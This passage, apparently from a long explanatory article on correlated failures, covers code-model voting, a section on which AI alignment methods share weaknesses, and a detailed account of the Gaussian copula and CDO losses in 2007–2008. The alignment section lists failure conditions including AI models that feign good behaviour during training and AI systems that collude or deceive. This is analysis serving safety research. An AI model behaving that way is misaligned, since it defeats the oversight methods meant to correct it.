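Groups of programs from a single model gained less from voting than mixed groups but were more often correct, probably because strong models produced more of the programs that passed the basic tests. A developer therefore can't choose between diversity and quality by looking at correlation alone. Of the factors Nogueira and colleagues varied, the model mattered most and the prompt style hardly mattered. The least correlated pair of models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, scored 0.80, while some pairs of weaker models scored 2.40.

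The measure treats all tests of a given type as equally hard, so it can't distinguish two explanations for the overlap. The models may share habits learned from similar data, or some tests may be harder for any programmer, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The difference doesn't matter for estimating how much voting will help, but it matters for reducing the overlap, because training a model on different data would help with shared habits and might do little about difficult tests.

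### Alignment methods that share weaknesses

Testing programs on a million inputs works because a reference program supplies the right answers. Methods meant to make advanced AI systems safe have no equivalent test, since the failures that matter most might appear only in systems more capable than today's. Dung and Mai therefore reasoned about which conditions would defeat which methods. Besides the five methods discussed at the start, they considered two that depart further from current practice. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result.

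The table below rearranges their judgments by condition.

| Condition | Methods they mark as vulnerable | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak supervision, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak supervision, representation engineering | None |
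| AI systems collude with each other | AI ratings, weak supervision, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak supervision, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human ratings, AI ratings, weak supervision, debate | None |
| Lessons from alignment training generalise dangerously | All except Scientist AI | None |

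These conditions play the same role as hard inputs do for software. If one holds, several methods are likely to fail together, even if their developers worked separately. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the weaknesses that the cheaper methods share, but Dung and Mai consider both vulnerable because of their cost. They doubt that private companies would pay for either, and suggest that publicly funded projects could.

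Dung and Mai warn that their lists of methods and conditions are only samples, and that some of the methods may not work together. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but companies now train most abilities first and adjust behaviour afterwards. Nobody has shown debate working in a leading general-purpose system. A calculation like the one with ten layers at 0.1 each therefore assumes both that developers can combine the layers and that the layers fail independently.

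The published table is also inconsistent with the text. It marks iterated amplification as free of both feigned good behaviour and collusion, but the text says that the AI systems working on separate subtasks "may be prone to deception" or collusion. A later passage supports the text by listing only debate and Scientist AI as possible exceptions to the danger of early deception. The table also marks Scientist AI as unclear on extreme capabilities, while the text calls that condition a failure mode. The October 2025 preprint has the same discrepancies.

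The difference between the table and the text affects which research looks most promising. Dung and Mai recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification partly because they have the fewest weaknesses. Iterated amplification has two weaknesses in the table, the same number as representation engineering, but four in the text. A developer who paired these two methods would face one shared weakness if the table is right and two if the text is right, the second being a model that learns early to feign good behaviour.

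## How the Gaussian copula joins separate default probabilities

Lenders in the 1990s could estimate how often a company of a given quality defaults (fails to repay its debts), but they had few records of companies defaulting together. Reactor analysts faced a similar problem with joint equipment failures. To value the slices of loan pools they were starting to sell, banks needed estimates of joint default, and the Gaussian copula became the standard way to produce them.

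### Who bears the losses in a pool

In a typical deal, an investment bank sets up a separate legal entity that buys a pool of loans or bonds. The entity pays for them by selling investors claims on the repayments, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Each CDO belongs to a tranche, which covers a slice of the pool's losses. The junior tranche takes the first losses until it has nothing left, and further losses then go to the next tranche up. Meissner calls this arrangement a waterfall in *Valuing CDOs with the Gaussian Copula*. Senior investors lose money last, so they accept a lower interest rate.

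Suppose a pool of many small loans is worth $100 million. Each loan has a 5 percent chance of default, and a loan that defaults is worth nothing. A junior tranche absorbs the first $10 million of losses, a middle tranche the next $10 million, and a senior tranche the remaining $80 million.

The pool's expected loss is $5 million however closely the defaults are linked, because the average of a total is the sum of the averages. Dependence changes which investors bear the loss. If the defaults are independent, very nearly 5 percent of the loans in a large pool default, so the junior tranche loses about $5 million and the others lose nothing. If the borrowers instead all default together or not at all, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the whole pool is lost. The expected loss is then $0.5 million for the junior tranche, $0.5 million for the middle one and $4 million for the senior one. The senior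 tranche's share of the expected loss rises from zero to four-fifths, though each loan is as likely to default as before.

### A shared factor and a threshold

Real pools lie between these extremes, and the one-factor Gaussian copula describes that middle ground with a single number, ρ (rho), between 0 and 1. It starts by giving each borrower i a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M is a factor that all the borrowers share, such as the state of the economy. Zᵢ is a factor that affects only borrower i, such as a lawsuit. The factors are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square roots ensure that every score follows the same bell curve and that the correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ.

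A borrower defaults if its score falls below a threshold. If the borrower's default probability is p, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = 5 percent, the threshold is −1.645.

Now suppose we know M. The borrower defaults if its private factor is low enough to bring the score below the threshold, that is, if √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ is less than Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M. The probability of that is:

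p(M) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × M) ÷ √(1 − ρ))

| Shared factor M | Default probability, ρ = 0.05 | Default probability, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (good year) | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0 (average year) | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| −1 | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| −2 | 11% | 26% |
| −3 (about one year in 740 is worse) | 16% | 50% |

Averaged over all values of M, both columns come to 5 percent. A higher ρ makes good years better and bad years much worse.

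Once the shared factor M is known, the defaults are independent, because only the private factors remain. Defaults are dependent only because we don't know in advance what sort of year it will be. The chance that two borrowers both default is therefore the average of p(M)², where p(M) is each borrower's chance of default given M. Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs has the same structure, with a hard input in place of a bad year.

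### How much of a large pool defaults

In a very large pool, the share of loans that default in a given year is almost exactly p(M). More than a share x of the pool therefore defaults only if M falls below the level at which p(M) equals x. Solving for that level gives the loss formula:

P(more than x of the pool defaults) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) ÷ √ρ)

If p is 5 percent and x is 20 percent, Φ⁻¹(x) is −0.842. With ρ at 0.05, the expression inside the outer brackets is (−1.645 + 0.975 × 0.842) ÷ 0.224, or −3.69, so the probability that more than 20 percent of the loans default is about 0.01 percent. With ρ at 0.3, the expression is (−1.645 + 0.837 × 0.842) ÷ 0.548, or −1.72, and the probability is about 4.3 percent, nearly 400 times higher. In a pool of 100 loans with independent defaults, the chance of more than 20 defaults would be about one in 48 million.

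The same model gives the expected loss of each tranche:

| Tranche | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, first $10 million | $5,000,000 | $4,931,000 | $3,790,000 | $500,000 |
| Middle, next $10 million | 0 | $69,000 | $835,000 | $500,000 |
| Senior, last $80 million | 0 | under $1,000 | $375,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Whole pool | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |

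An analyst who uses a correlation of 0.05 when the right value is 0.3 gets the pool's expected loss exactly right but understates the senior tranche's expected loss by a factor of about 2,000.

The scores follow a bell curve, but the pool's losses do not. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, calculates how much capital a lender needs to keep the chance of losses exceeding it to one in 1,000. With a default probability of 1 percent and ρ at 0.4, the lender needs capital equal to 11.0 standard deviations of the loss, or about 30 percent of the pool's value. If losses followed a bell curve, it would need 3.1 standard deviations, or about 9 percent.

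The formula assumes that all the loans have the same default probability, maturity and correlation. The loans can differ in size as long as a few don't dominate the portfolio. As a check, Vasicek reports a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, with default probabilities from 0.02 to 6.4 percent and 14 shared factors instead of one. The formula fitted the tail of the simulated losses reasonably well, which supports the simplification. But the simulation also drew its factors from normal distributions, so it could not test the assumption of normality.

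### What Vasicek, CreditMetrics and Li each contributed

The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek built the model in the 1980s for a firm that wanted banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a larger, more varied pool. To set fair terms, the firm needed to know the chance of several defaults at once. Banks did not take up the idea, but the model survived. Vasicek's *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (1991) derives the large-pool formula and includes his 1987 memo on pools of any size. Both were confidential, though copies circulated.

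In *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, which draws on 114 interviews with people in the market, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report that Vasicek had almost no data on how companies' fortunes move together. He used the standard model of asset values and, for convenience, the most familiar form of dependence, the normal (Gaussian) distribution.

CreditMetrics, which J.P. Morgan released in 1997, brought this approach into wide use. It dropped Vasicek's assumption that loans are identical and used correlated normal random numbers to simulate many possible years, counting the losses in each. It also covered credit-rating upgrades and downgrades as well as defaults. J.P. Morgan's *CreditMetrics Technical Document* (1997) says that credit events are often too rare, or the records too poor, to estimate correlations directly, so the system inferred the links between companies from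 stock-market indices. Koyluoglu and Hickman (1998), in *Reconcilable differences*, wrote models of this type in terms of a single shared factor and credited that version to Vasicek.

CreditMetrics covered a single period, typically a year, and modeled only whether each borrower defaulted within it. But a CDO can last five or ten years, and its value also depends on when the defaults come. David Li, a statistician with actuarial training, addressed this in *On Default Correlation* (2000), a paper for the RiskMetrics Group. The paper treats default like a death, so each company has a survival time. Analysts could work out the probabilities for each company's survival time from its bond prices, but Li still had to link the survival times of different companies.

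He borrowed the tool from actuaries, who were using it for the "broken heart" effect, in which the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. A copula is a function that takes the separate probabilities of several events and returns their joint probability. For independent events with probabilities u and v, the copula is u × v. For events that always coincide as far as their probabilities allow, it is the smaller of u and v. The Gaussian copula lies between these when ρ is between 0 and 1:

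C(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); ρ)

Φ₂ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below the given thresholds. This is the same model of scores and thresholds, and Li proved that CreditMetrics was already using it. He added survival times and a general framework that let an analyst replace the Gaussian copula with another. He wrote that the problem of choosing a joint distribution to match the separate ones "has no unique solution", and he did not claim that the Gaussian was the right choice.

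One of his examples is a contract that pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. The contract is worth 58 cents if the defaults are independent, and 16 cents, the same as a contract on one company, if the companies always default together. The seller of this contract therefore prefers the companies to default together, unlike the senior investor in a CDO, who prefers the defaults to be independent.

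Simulation was slow. MacKenzie and Spears describe one bank that needed more than 40 hours of computing to work out how to hedge its CDO positions, which banks often had to do daily. Quantitative analysts at BNP Paribas and elsewhere removed the need for simulation by assuming that all the correlation came from a few shared factors, and most banks used just one. Computing time was therefore an important reason for using a single factor.

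### One pool with several correlations

In 2003 and 2004, banks set up markets in standard tranches. Each market was based on a fixed list of companies, such as 125 North American firms with good credit ratings, and anyone could see the prices. The model calculates a tranche's price from ρ, but traders could now run it backwards, starting with the market price and looking for the ρ that would produce it, known as the implied correlation.

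If the model were right, the prices of all the tranches in a pool would imply the same ρ, because ρ describes the borrowers and the tranches share the same borrowers. In practice the implied values differed, a pattern traders call the correlation skew. The most likely explanation is that joint defaults don't follow the Gaussian pattern, so no single ρ can fit both moderate and extreme losses. But prices also reflect supply and demand. MacKenzie and Spears note that investors were keenest on the middle tranches, which could have pushed up their prices and made their risk look smaller than it was.

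The prices of some middle tranches fit two values of ρ, or none. In the example above, the middle tranche's expected loss rises from nothing to about $1.03 million as ρ rises from 0 to about 0.6, because losses begin to spill over from the junior tranche. The expected loss then falls to $0.5 million as ρ rises further, because losses tend to be either very small or very large. A price that implies an expected loss of $835,000 therefore fits a ρ of 0.3 and also one of about 0.9. No ρ fits a price that implies $1.2 million, because that is above the maximum expected loss.

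A team at J.P. Morgan avoided this by working with tranches that all start from the first dollar of loss. One European index had traded tranches for losses of 0–3, 3–6, 6–9, 9–12 and 12–22 percent. The team used their prices to infer prices for tranches of 0–6, 0–9, 0–12 and 0–22 percent. The expected loss of a tranche that starts at zero always falls as ρ rises, so each price fits a single ρ. The team called this base correlation, and other banks soon adopted it. One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees said that the model now "fits the market exactly". That is weak evidence for the model, because it had a separate ρ for each tranche and could have matched almost any set of sensible prices.

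### Extreme events

Senior tranches lose money only in extreme years, so their value depends on how closely the worst outcomes are linked. The usual measure is tail dependence, which *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient* (Frahm, Junker and Schmidt, 2005) describes as the amount of dependence in the corner of a joint distribution where both variables are extreme. For two borrowers, it is the limit that the probability of one defaulting, given that the other has, approaches as defaults become rarer. If that limit is zero, there is no tail dependence.

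| Default probability of each borrower | Chance that a second defaults if the first has: independent | Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.3 | Beta factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 5.6% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 10% |

In the Gaussian column, the chance of a second default given the first shrinks to zero as defaults become rarer, for every ρ below 1. Statisticians say that the extremes become independent in the limit, but the phrase can mislead. At a default probability of 0.01 percent, joint default is still about 40 times as likely as multiplying the separate probabilities would suggest. The link also weakens as events become rarer under the *Reactor Safety Study*'s geometric mean, but at this probability the copula's joint probability is less than half of that method's.

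A Student t copula keeps extreme outcomes linked. It multiplies every borrower's score by the same random number, which is usually close to 1 but occasionally much larger. When it is large, scores already below average drop much further, and many borrowers cross the default threshold at once. The degrees of freedom setting controls how often that happens. With 4 degrees of freedom and ρ at 0.3, once one borrower defaults, the chance that a second does too approaches about 16 percent as defaults become rarer. With ρ at 0 it still approaches about 8 percent, so two borrowers whose scores are uncorrelated can still be dependent.

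Mathematicians in Zürich had warned about such differences years before the losses of 2007 and 2008. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Pitfalls and alternatives*, told risk managers that correlation is only a linear measure of how variables move together, and proposed another way to handle dependence. Their longer paper, *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, published in a 2002 book, explains that correlation is a natural measure for normal distributions and the wider family of elliptical distributions, but that risk managers need to understand dependence beyond it. The paper warns against relying on a correlation number and recommends describing dependence with copulas. A bank that followed this advice would still have had to choose a copula, with very few extreme years to guide the choice.

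*Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models* (Babbs and Johnson, 1999) found that the probability of severe losses can vary extremely widely even when the default probability and the default correlation between pairs of borrowers are fixed. In the example with ρ at 0.3, each borrower defaults with probability 5 percent, and both borrowers in a pair default with probability 0.71 percent. In a large pool, those two figures are consistent with any probability between 0 and 17 percent that a fifth or more of the loans default. The Gaussian copula gives 4.3 percent because it uses the normal distribution.

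### The copula beside the beta factor

The Gaussian copula and the beta factor both replace the assumption of independence with one number for the strength of a shared cause. One of the alternatives to the Gaussian that Li lists works much like Fleming's model: C(u, v) = (1 − ρ)uv + ρ × min(u, v). With weight ρ the two companies' default times are perfectly dependent, and otherwise they are independent.

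The copula's shared cause varies in degree, unlike Fleming's, which either makes every component fail or has no effect. A bad year raises every borrower's default probability without making any default certain. A beta factor of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.3 give almost the same chance that two borrowers will both default, but very different chances of large losses.

| Share of a large pool that defaults | Gaussian copula, ρ = 0.3 | Beta factor of 0.1 |
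|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| 50% or more | 0.13% | 0.5% |
| 80% or more | 0.0009% | 0.5% |

The beta factor has tail dependence and the Gaussian copula has none, yet the copula gives more than eight times the chance of losing a fifth of the pool. *Correlation, Tail Dependence and Diversification* makes a related point about insurance, that risks with tail dependence are not always harder to diversify. If the beta factor were right, investors in the middle tranche would be safer than under the copula, but investors in the most senior slices would be less safe. The copula is more plausible for loans, since even a severe recession leaves many borrowers solvent, while Fleming's beta factor is more plausible for three pumps in a room that floods.

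Reactor analysts estimate β from recorded equipment failures, whereas bankers inferred ρ from share prices, and later from the prices of the tranches that the model was supposed to value. Both models hold their number constant, although borrowers may become more closely linked in a crisis.

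## Whether the copula caused the losses of 2007 and 2008

House prices fell across the United States from 2006. Banks and insurers then lost well over $100 billion on securities built from mortgages, much of it on slices that rating agencies had given their highest grade, AAA. *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009), an article in *Wired*, put much of the blame on Li's version of the Gaussian copula.

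Salmon argued that banks lacked a long record of borrowers defaulting together, so they took the correlation from the prices of credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure a lender against default. These contracts had existed for less than a decade, and house prices had soared throughout, so the correlation looked low. A low correlation let banks turn almost any pool of debts into mostly AAA securities, and the CDO market grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006. When house prices fell nationwide, many borrowers defaulted together. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, had warned banks that the copula was unsuitable for valuing securities or managing risk.

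The same article contains a milder view. Kai Gilkes, who had spent ten years at rating agencies, told Salmon that Li "can't be blamed", and Salmon accepts that the danger came from every trader using the formula. Gilkes's explanation for why the agencies had not allowed for a fall in house prices concerns their business more than anyone's mathematics. He said that if they had allowed for one, they would never have rated a CDO backed by mortgages.

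Four mistakes could have made the ratings too high. The copula may have the wrong shape, so that extreme losses look too rare, and this is the only one of the four that would be a flaw in the formula itself. Analysts may also have entered too low a correlation, entered too low a default probability for each debt, or misjudged what happens when the debts in a pool are themselves slices of other pools.

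### Why traders kept a formula they distrusted

Salmon describes bankers who ignored the formula's limits. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, the companion to their history of the formula, found that the banks' own modellers knew those limits well. Anyone interviewed after a crash has a reason to claim earlier doubts, so MacKenzie and Spears rely most on five modellers who had given their opinion before it. Four of the five criticised the formula, and one called it an elaborate interpolation that did not deserve the name of a model. The fifth, the most junior, liked its speed and flexibility but admitted that it underestimated the probability of extreme events. Five is a small sample. One of the critics was promoting a rival model, but the other three had helped to develop the formula.

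Banks kept using the copula largely because of how they record profits. Suppose a bank sells a ten-year CDO deal for $100 million and its model values the deal at $95 million. If the accountants accept that valuation, the trader can record a $5 million profit at once and collect a bonus on it that year. If they don't, the bank records $500,000 a year, and the trader will probably have left long before the ten years are up.

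After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors grew stricter about such profits and wanted inputs that anyone could observe. The correlation of share prices, which banks had been using, was easy to dispute. Auditors accepted a ρ worked back from the prices of the standard tranches, partly because the whole market used the same formula.

Risk controllers used the formula too, to check that traders had hedged their positions. A trader with a better model would have appeared badly hedged, and might have lost money for years while everyone else set prices the old way. Each month a data service called Totem asked banks to price the same hypothetical CDOs and let them compare their prices with the rest of the market's. Even J.P. Morgan, which had invented base correlation, began using it for its own valuations only a year later, because other banks had. One modeller said a model's most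 important use in a bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L", meaning profit and loss.

So Salmon's claim that users trusted the formula too much is wrong for this group. His observation that everyone used the same formula is better supported, since the shared standard let traders collect bonuses years before anyone knew whether their deals were sound.

### Days when no correlation fitted the prices

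The standard broke down for a time in 2005. Banks had sold the middle tranches of corporate pools to many investors, which left the banks with more insurance on those tranches than they wanted. They passed some of it to hedge funds. A typical fund bought insurance on the middle tranche of a standard pool and sold insurance on the lowest tranche, in proportions chosen so that it would roughly break even whether companies in general became safer or riskier. The fund earned more from the insurance it sold than it paid for what it bought. But the position stayed balanced only if the correlation did not fall.

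On 5 May 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford below investment grade, while the economy was generally healthy. Trouble at one or two companies threatens the lowest tranche and hardly affects the middle one. A large hedge fund then apparently decided to close its position by buying insurance on the lowest tranche and selling it on the middle one. Funds with similar positions did the same, and each trade moved prices further against the funds that still held them. On some days traders could find no correlation value that reproduced the market prices.

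Several hedge funds and some banks took large losses, though none failed spectacularly. A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models almost infallible. One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees disagreed, saying no trader was stupid enough to think such a hedge worked if anything else changed. Either way, the episode did not lead banks to change the formula.

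The same problem returned in 2007 and was worse, this time for the most senior tranches, because the model caps their expected loss whatever ρ a trader enters. Take the $100 million pool with a 5 percent default probability, and suppose, as banks then did, that lenders always recover 40 percent of a defaulted loan. A senior tranche's expected loss is highest when ρ is 1. The whole pool then defaults together one time in 20 and loses $60 million, of which a tranche that covers losses above $30 million bears $30 million. Its expected loss is therefore at most a twentieth of $30 million, or $1.5 million. In the crisis, investors were so afraid of a general collapse that they paid more for insurance on senior tranches than such caps allowed.

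Banks adjusted the formula by assuming that lenders recover less in bad years. If lenders recover 10 percent when the whole pool defaults, and the chance of that is 1 in 30, the pool's expected loss is still $3 million, but the ceiling on the senior tranche's expected loss rises to $2 million. This restored the fit on most days, and the Gaussian copula remained the standard.

The desks that traded corporate CDOs this way lost a lot of money. One of their modellers said in 2010 that a billion-dollar loss would be very notable in normal times. But MacKenzie and Spears estimate that it takes a loss of $20 billion to $50 billion to bring down a global bank, and losses of that size came from another part of the market.

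### Slices cut from slices

Citigroup lost $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion on CDOs whose pools contained mortgage-backed securities. To build these CDOs, banks first pooled thousands of mortgages, often subprime (loans to people with poor credit records), and cut the pool into tranches. About four-fifths of a typical subprime pool was rated AAA, and thin slices near the bottom were rated BBB, which is near the lower edge of investment grade. The banks then gathered BBB slices from many pools into a CDO and cut that into tranches too, and most of the CDO was also rated AAA.

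The rating agencies followed the same two stages, with a separate team for each. The CDO team took the mortgage team's ratings as given and analysed the slices much as it would have corporate bonds. When Standard & Poor's introduced its CDO software in November 2001, it set the correlation between two mortgage securities of the same kind at 0.3, the figure it used for two companies in the same industry. MacKenzie and Spears describe such figures as largely judgment, because there were hardly any defaults to learn from. More data from those years might have made the estimates worse, because losses on pairs of American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 had a correlation of only about 0.06.

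This history contradicts two parts of Salmon's account. The agencies did not take the correlation for mortgage securities from default swap prices. They were also mostly still using one-period models like CreditMetrics, which came before Li's paper. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spears think Salmon is "quite wrong" to focus on Li.

A correlation of 0.3 may be reasonable for loans and still be badly wrong for slices of loan pools. In the earlier pool, each loan defaults with probability 5 percent and ρ is 0.3. Suppose a thin slice is wiped out as soon as a fifth of the loans default, which has a probability of 4.3 percent. Suppose also that there are a hundred such pools from different parts of the country, all exposed to the same national economy. In a large pool only the shared factor matters, so a year bad enough to wipe out one slice wipes out all one hundred, and the correlation between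 slices is 1.

A bank buys those hundred slices and issues a senior tranche that loses money only if more than half of them fail. The estimated chance of that loss depends on the correlation an analyst assumes between the slices.

| Correlation assumed between slices | Chance that more than half of them fail |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 4.3% |

Real mortgage pools differ in their loans and locations, so the true correlation is below 1. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one rating agency estimated it out of curiosity by applying Vasicek's formula to the mortgages themselves, and got about 0.8. If the correlation is 0.8, an analyst who assumes 0.3 understates the senior tranche's risk by a factor of about 30. The specialists were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs, considered their method crude, and never wrote up the result.

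Cordell, Huang and Williams (2011), in *Collateral Damage*, counted 727 CDOs of this broad type issued between 1999 and 2007, worth $641 billion, and estimated that investors would have to write off $420 billion, or 65 percent. If three-quarters of the total was rated AAA and the lower tranches lost everything, the AAA tranches must have lost more than half their value.

Many of these CDOs also depended on the same securities. Cordell and colleagues found that about 5,500 BBB bonds backed by subprime mortgages appeared in CDOs about 37,000 times, or nearly seven times each on average. A bond could appear in several CDOs because a CDO could insure it, and bear its losses, without owning it. An investor who bought several CDOs to spread the risk might therefore have been exposed to the same bond several times.

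### Changing one assumption at a time

Coval, Jurek and Stafford simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) to see how much each mistake matters. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of default within five years and paid back half its value if it defaulted. The correlation was 0.2 within a pool and zero between pools. They cut each pool into a junior tranche that bore the first 6 percent of losses, a middle tranche that bore the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche. Then they combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and cut it at the same points. They rated each tranche by comparing its chance of loss with the default records of bonds.

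The table gives the ratings, leaving out the plus and minus signs.

| Tranche | Starting assumptions | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool, middle | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Original pool, senior | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Repackaged, middle | AAA | B | C | BBB | Too low to rate |
| Repackaged, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

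The original senior tranche loses its AAA rating easily, because investment-grade ratings cover such a narrow range of default rates that a tiny increase in risk can lower a security several grades. Its investors are hardly hurt, since doubling the default probability to 10 percent reduces the tranche's expected payoff by only 0.01 percent. The same doubling halves the expected payoff of the repackaged middle tranche, which had also been rated AAA. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 reduces the middle tranche's expected payoff by 25 percent.

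Errors in the correlation and the default probability therefore do little harm to senior investors after one round of slicing but can do a lot after two. The simulation also makes repackaging look safer than it was, because it treats the 40 pools as independent, while real mortgage pools were all exposed to the same housing market. The assumed independence is part of the reason the repackaged senior tranche keeps its AAA rating through most of the changes.

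Coval and colleagues used a version of the Gaussian copula in every run, so they could not test its shape. A rough calculation can take the shape into account. In June 2006, Standard & Poor's software gave a BBB mortgage security a 0.488 percent chance of defaulting within three years. By July 2009, 56 percent of the BBB subprime securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had defaulted. The loss formula gives the chance that at least that share of a large pool defaults.

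| Assumptions | Chance that 56% or more default |
|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, default probability 0.488%, ρ = 0.3 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| Student t copula with 4 degrees of freedom, other figures unchanged | 1 in 3,100 |
| Default probability raised to 5% | 1 in 1,700 |
| ρ raised to 0.8 | 1 in 660 |
| Default probability 5% and ρ = 0.8 | 1 in 36 |

Each change makes the outcome hundreds or thousands of times more likely, but any one change would still leave it surprising. An analyst with evidence from this disaster alone could blame the formula's shape, the correlation or the default probability. To separate these explanations, the analyst would need evidence from securities that shared some of these features but not others.

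### What the ratings actually followed

Part of the error came from adjustments made outside the models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading rating agency often made its AAA tranches larger than its own main model justified. The adjustments were largest where the model allowed the least AAA, and the CDOs that received larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An earlier version of the paper put the average excess at 12.1 percent and reported that the model's direct output was more accurate than the published ratings, though the model could still have been far too optimistic.

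Competition between agencies may explain some of the adjustments. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that Standard & Poor's and Moody's disagreed considerably about default correlations, yet usually ended up with AAA tranches of the same size. An agency adjusted its result upward when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. If competition drove these adjustments, an agency that corrected its correlation estimate might have undone much of the correction by hand, or lost the business.

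*Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis* (Nickerson and Griffin, 2017) presents evidence that the agencies' correlations were too low even for simpler pools. For CDOs backed by corporate loans, the agencies assumed a default correlation of 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 after it, while the paper's estimate is 0.12. These figures appear to measure the correlation between defaults themselves, which is much lower than ρ. In the pool with a 5 percent default probability, a ρ of 0.3 corresponds to a default correlation of about 0.1. The agencies' error was therefore large and lasted after the crisis, but corporate CDOs did not bring the banks close to failure.

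### House prices and the case against blaming models

Some economists think that models played a minor role and that nearly everyone expected house prices to keep rising. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, cite an August 2005 report by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Its analysts calculated that if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years, a subprime pool would lose about 17 percent of its value. That estimate was sensible, but they gave the scenario, which they called a meltdown, a probability of only 5 percent, and prices later fell further than it assumed.

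Other evidence suggests that some of the people who rated the securities had hardly considered a fall in house prices. Coval and colleagues quote an investment manager's account of a March 2007 call in which staff at the rating agency Fitch said their model assumed steadily rising prices. The staff said the model would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for an extended period.

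Foote and colleagues are right that no model could have made up for a wrong forecast of house prices. But the AAA ratings on CDOs made from BBB slices were indefensible even on Lehman's optimistic forecast. If a pool lost 17 percent, its AAA slices would have survived, because about a fifth of a typical pool lay beneath them. The BBB slices near the bottom would probably have been worthless, along with most of any CDO made from them. An investor who accepted Lehman's forecast would have put the chance of such a disaster at about 5 percent. Fitch's records, which Coval and colleagues reproduce, show that 0.19 percent of AAA corporate bonds defaulted within ten years.

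*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) measured losses on mortgage securities issued without a government guarantee. Those rated AAA had lost an average of 2.3 percent by the end of 2013, and the subprime ones among them did particularly well. Investors who sold in the panic lost far more, and government support for the economy probably helped the borrowers who kept paying. Still, the AAA securities went through the same fall in house prices as the CDOs and lost a small fraction as much.

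### The mistake that mattered most

Comparing losses across securities helps to separate the effects of the four mistakes. Corporate CDOs relied on the same copula as mortgage CDOs, with correlations that were too low, and their losses were painful but did not threaten the financial system. AAA mortgage securities depended on the same house prices as mortgage CDOs, and their losses were fairly small. The catastrophic losses were on mortgage CDOs, the only one of the three that repackaged slices of mortgage pools. The comparison is imperfect because companies suffered less in 2008 than subprime borrowers did. But the evidence points most strongly to repackaging, and in particular to the assumption that slices of mortgage pools were as weakly correlated as ordinary corporate bonds.

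The evidence against the default probabilities is the next strongest. Without a fall in house prices, the repackaged securities might have kept paying for years without anyone discovering how closely they were linked. The evidence against the copula's shape is the weakest. A different copula would have made the outcome less surprising, as the calculation for BBB securities shows, but slices of large pools that depend on one national factor also fail together under the Gaussian copula. Analysts could have found this with the formula they already had, as the specialists who arrived at 0.8 did.

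There is some evidence that better modelling would have helped. Goldman Sachs estimated the default probabilities and correlations of mortgage CDOs from market prices, and began to leave the subprime market late in 2006. MacKenzie and Spears suspect that the modelling contributed to that decision, but lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

The way people used the model did more harm. Standard & Poor's let anyone download its software, and some CDO builders ran programs to find the highest-yielding securities, generally the riskiest, that would still produce a large AAA tranche. Demand from CDOs also displaced the traditional buyers of BBB mortgage slices, who had typically examined the underlying loans very carefully. The agencies had estimated default probabilities from years when those buyers were still checking loans, and the CDOs that replaced them relied on those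 estimates.

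## Dependence that strengthens in a crisis

Losses on American mortgage pools were barely correlated while house prices rose, but many pools failed together when prices fell. Analysts usually have to measure dependence in ordinary times, when most of the data is collected. If failures become more closely linked in bad times, those measurements will be too low for the events that matter most.

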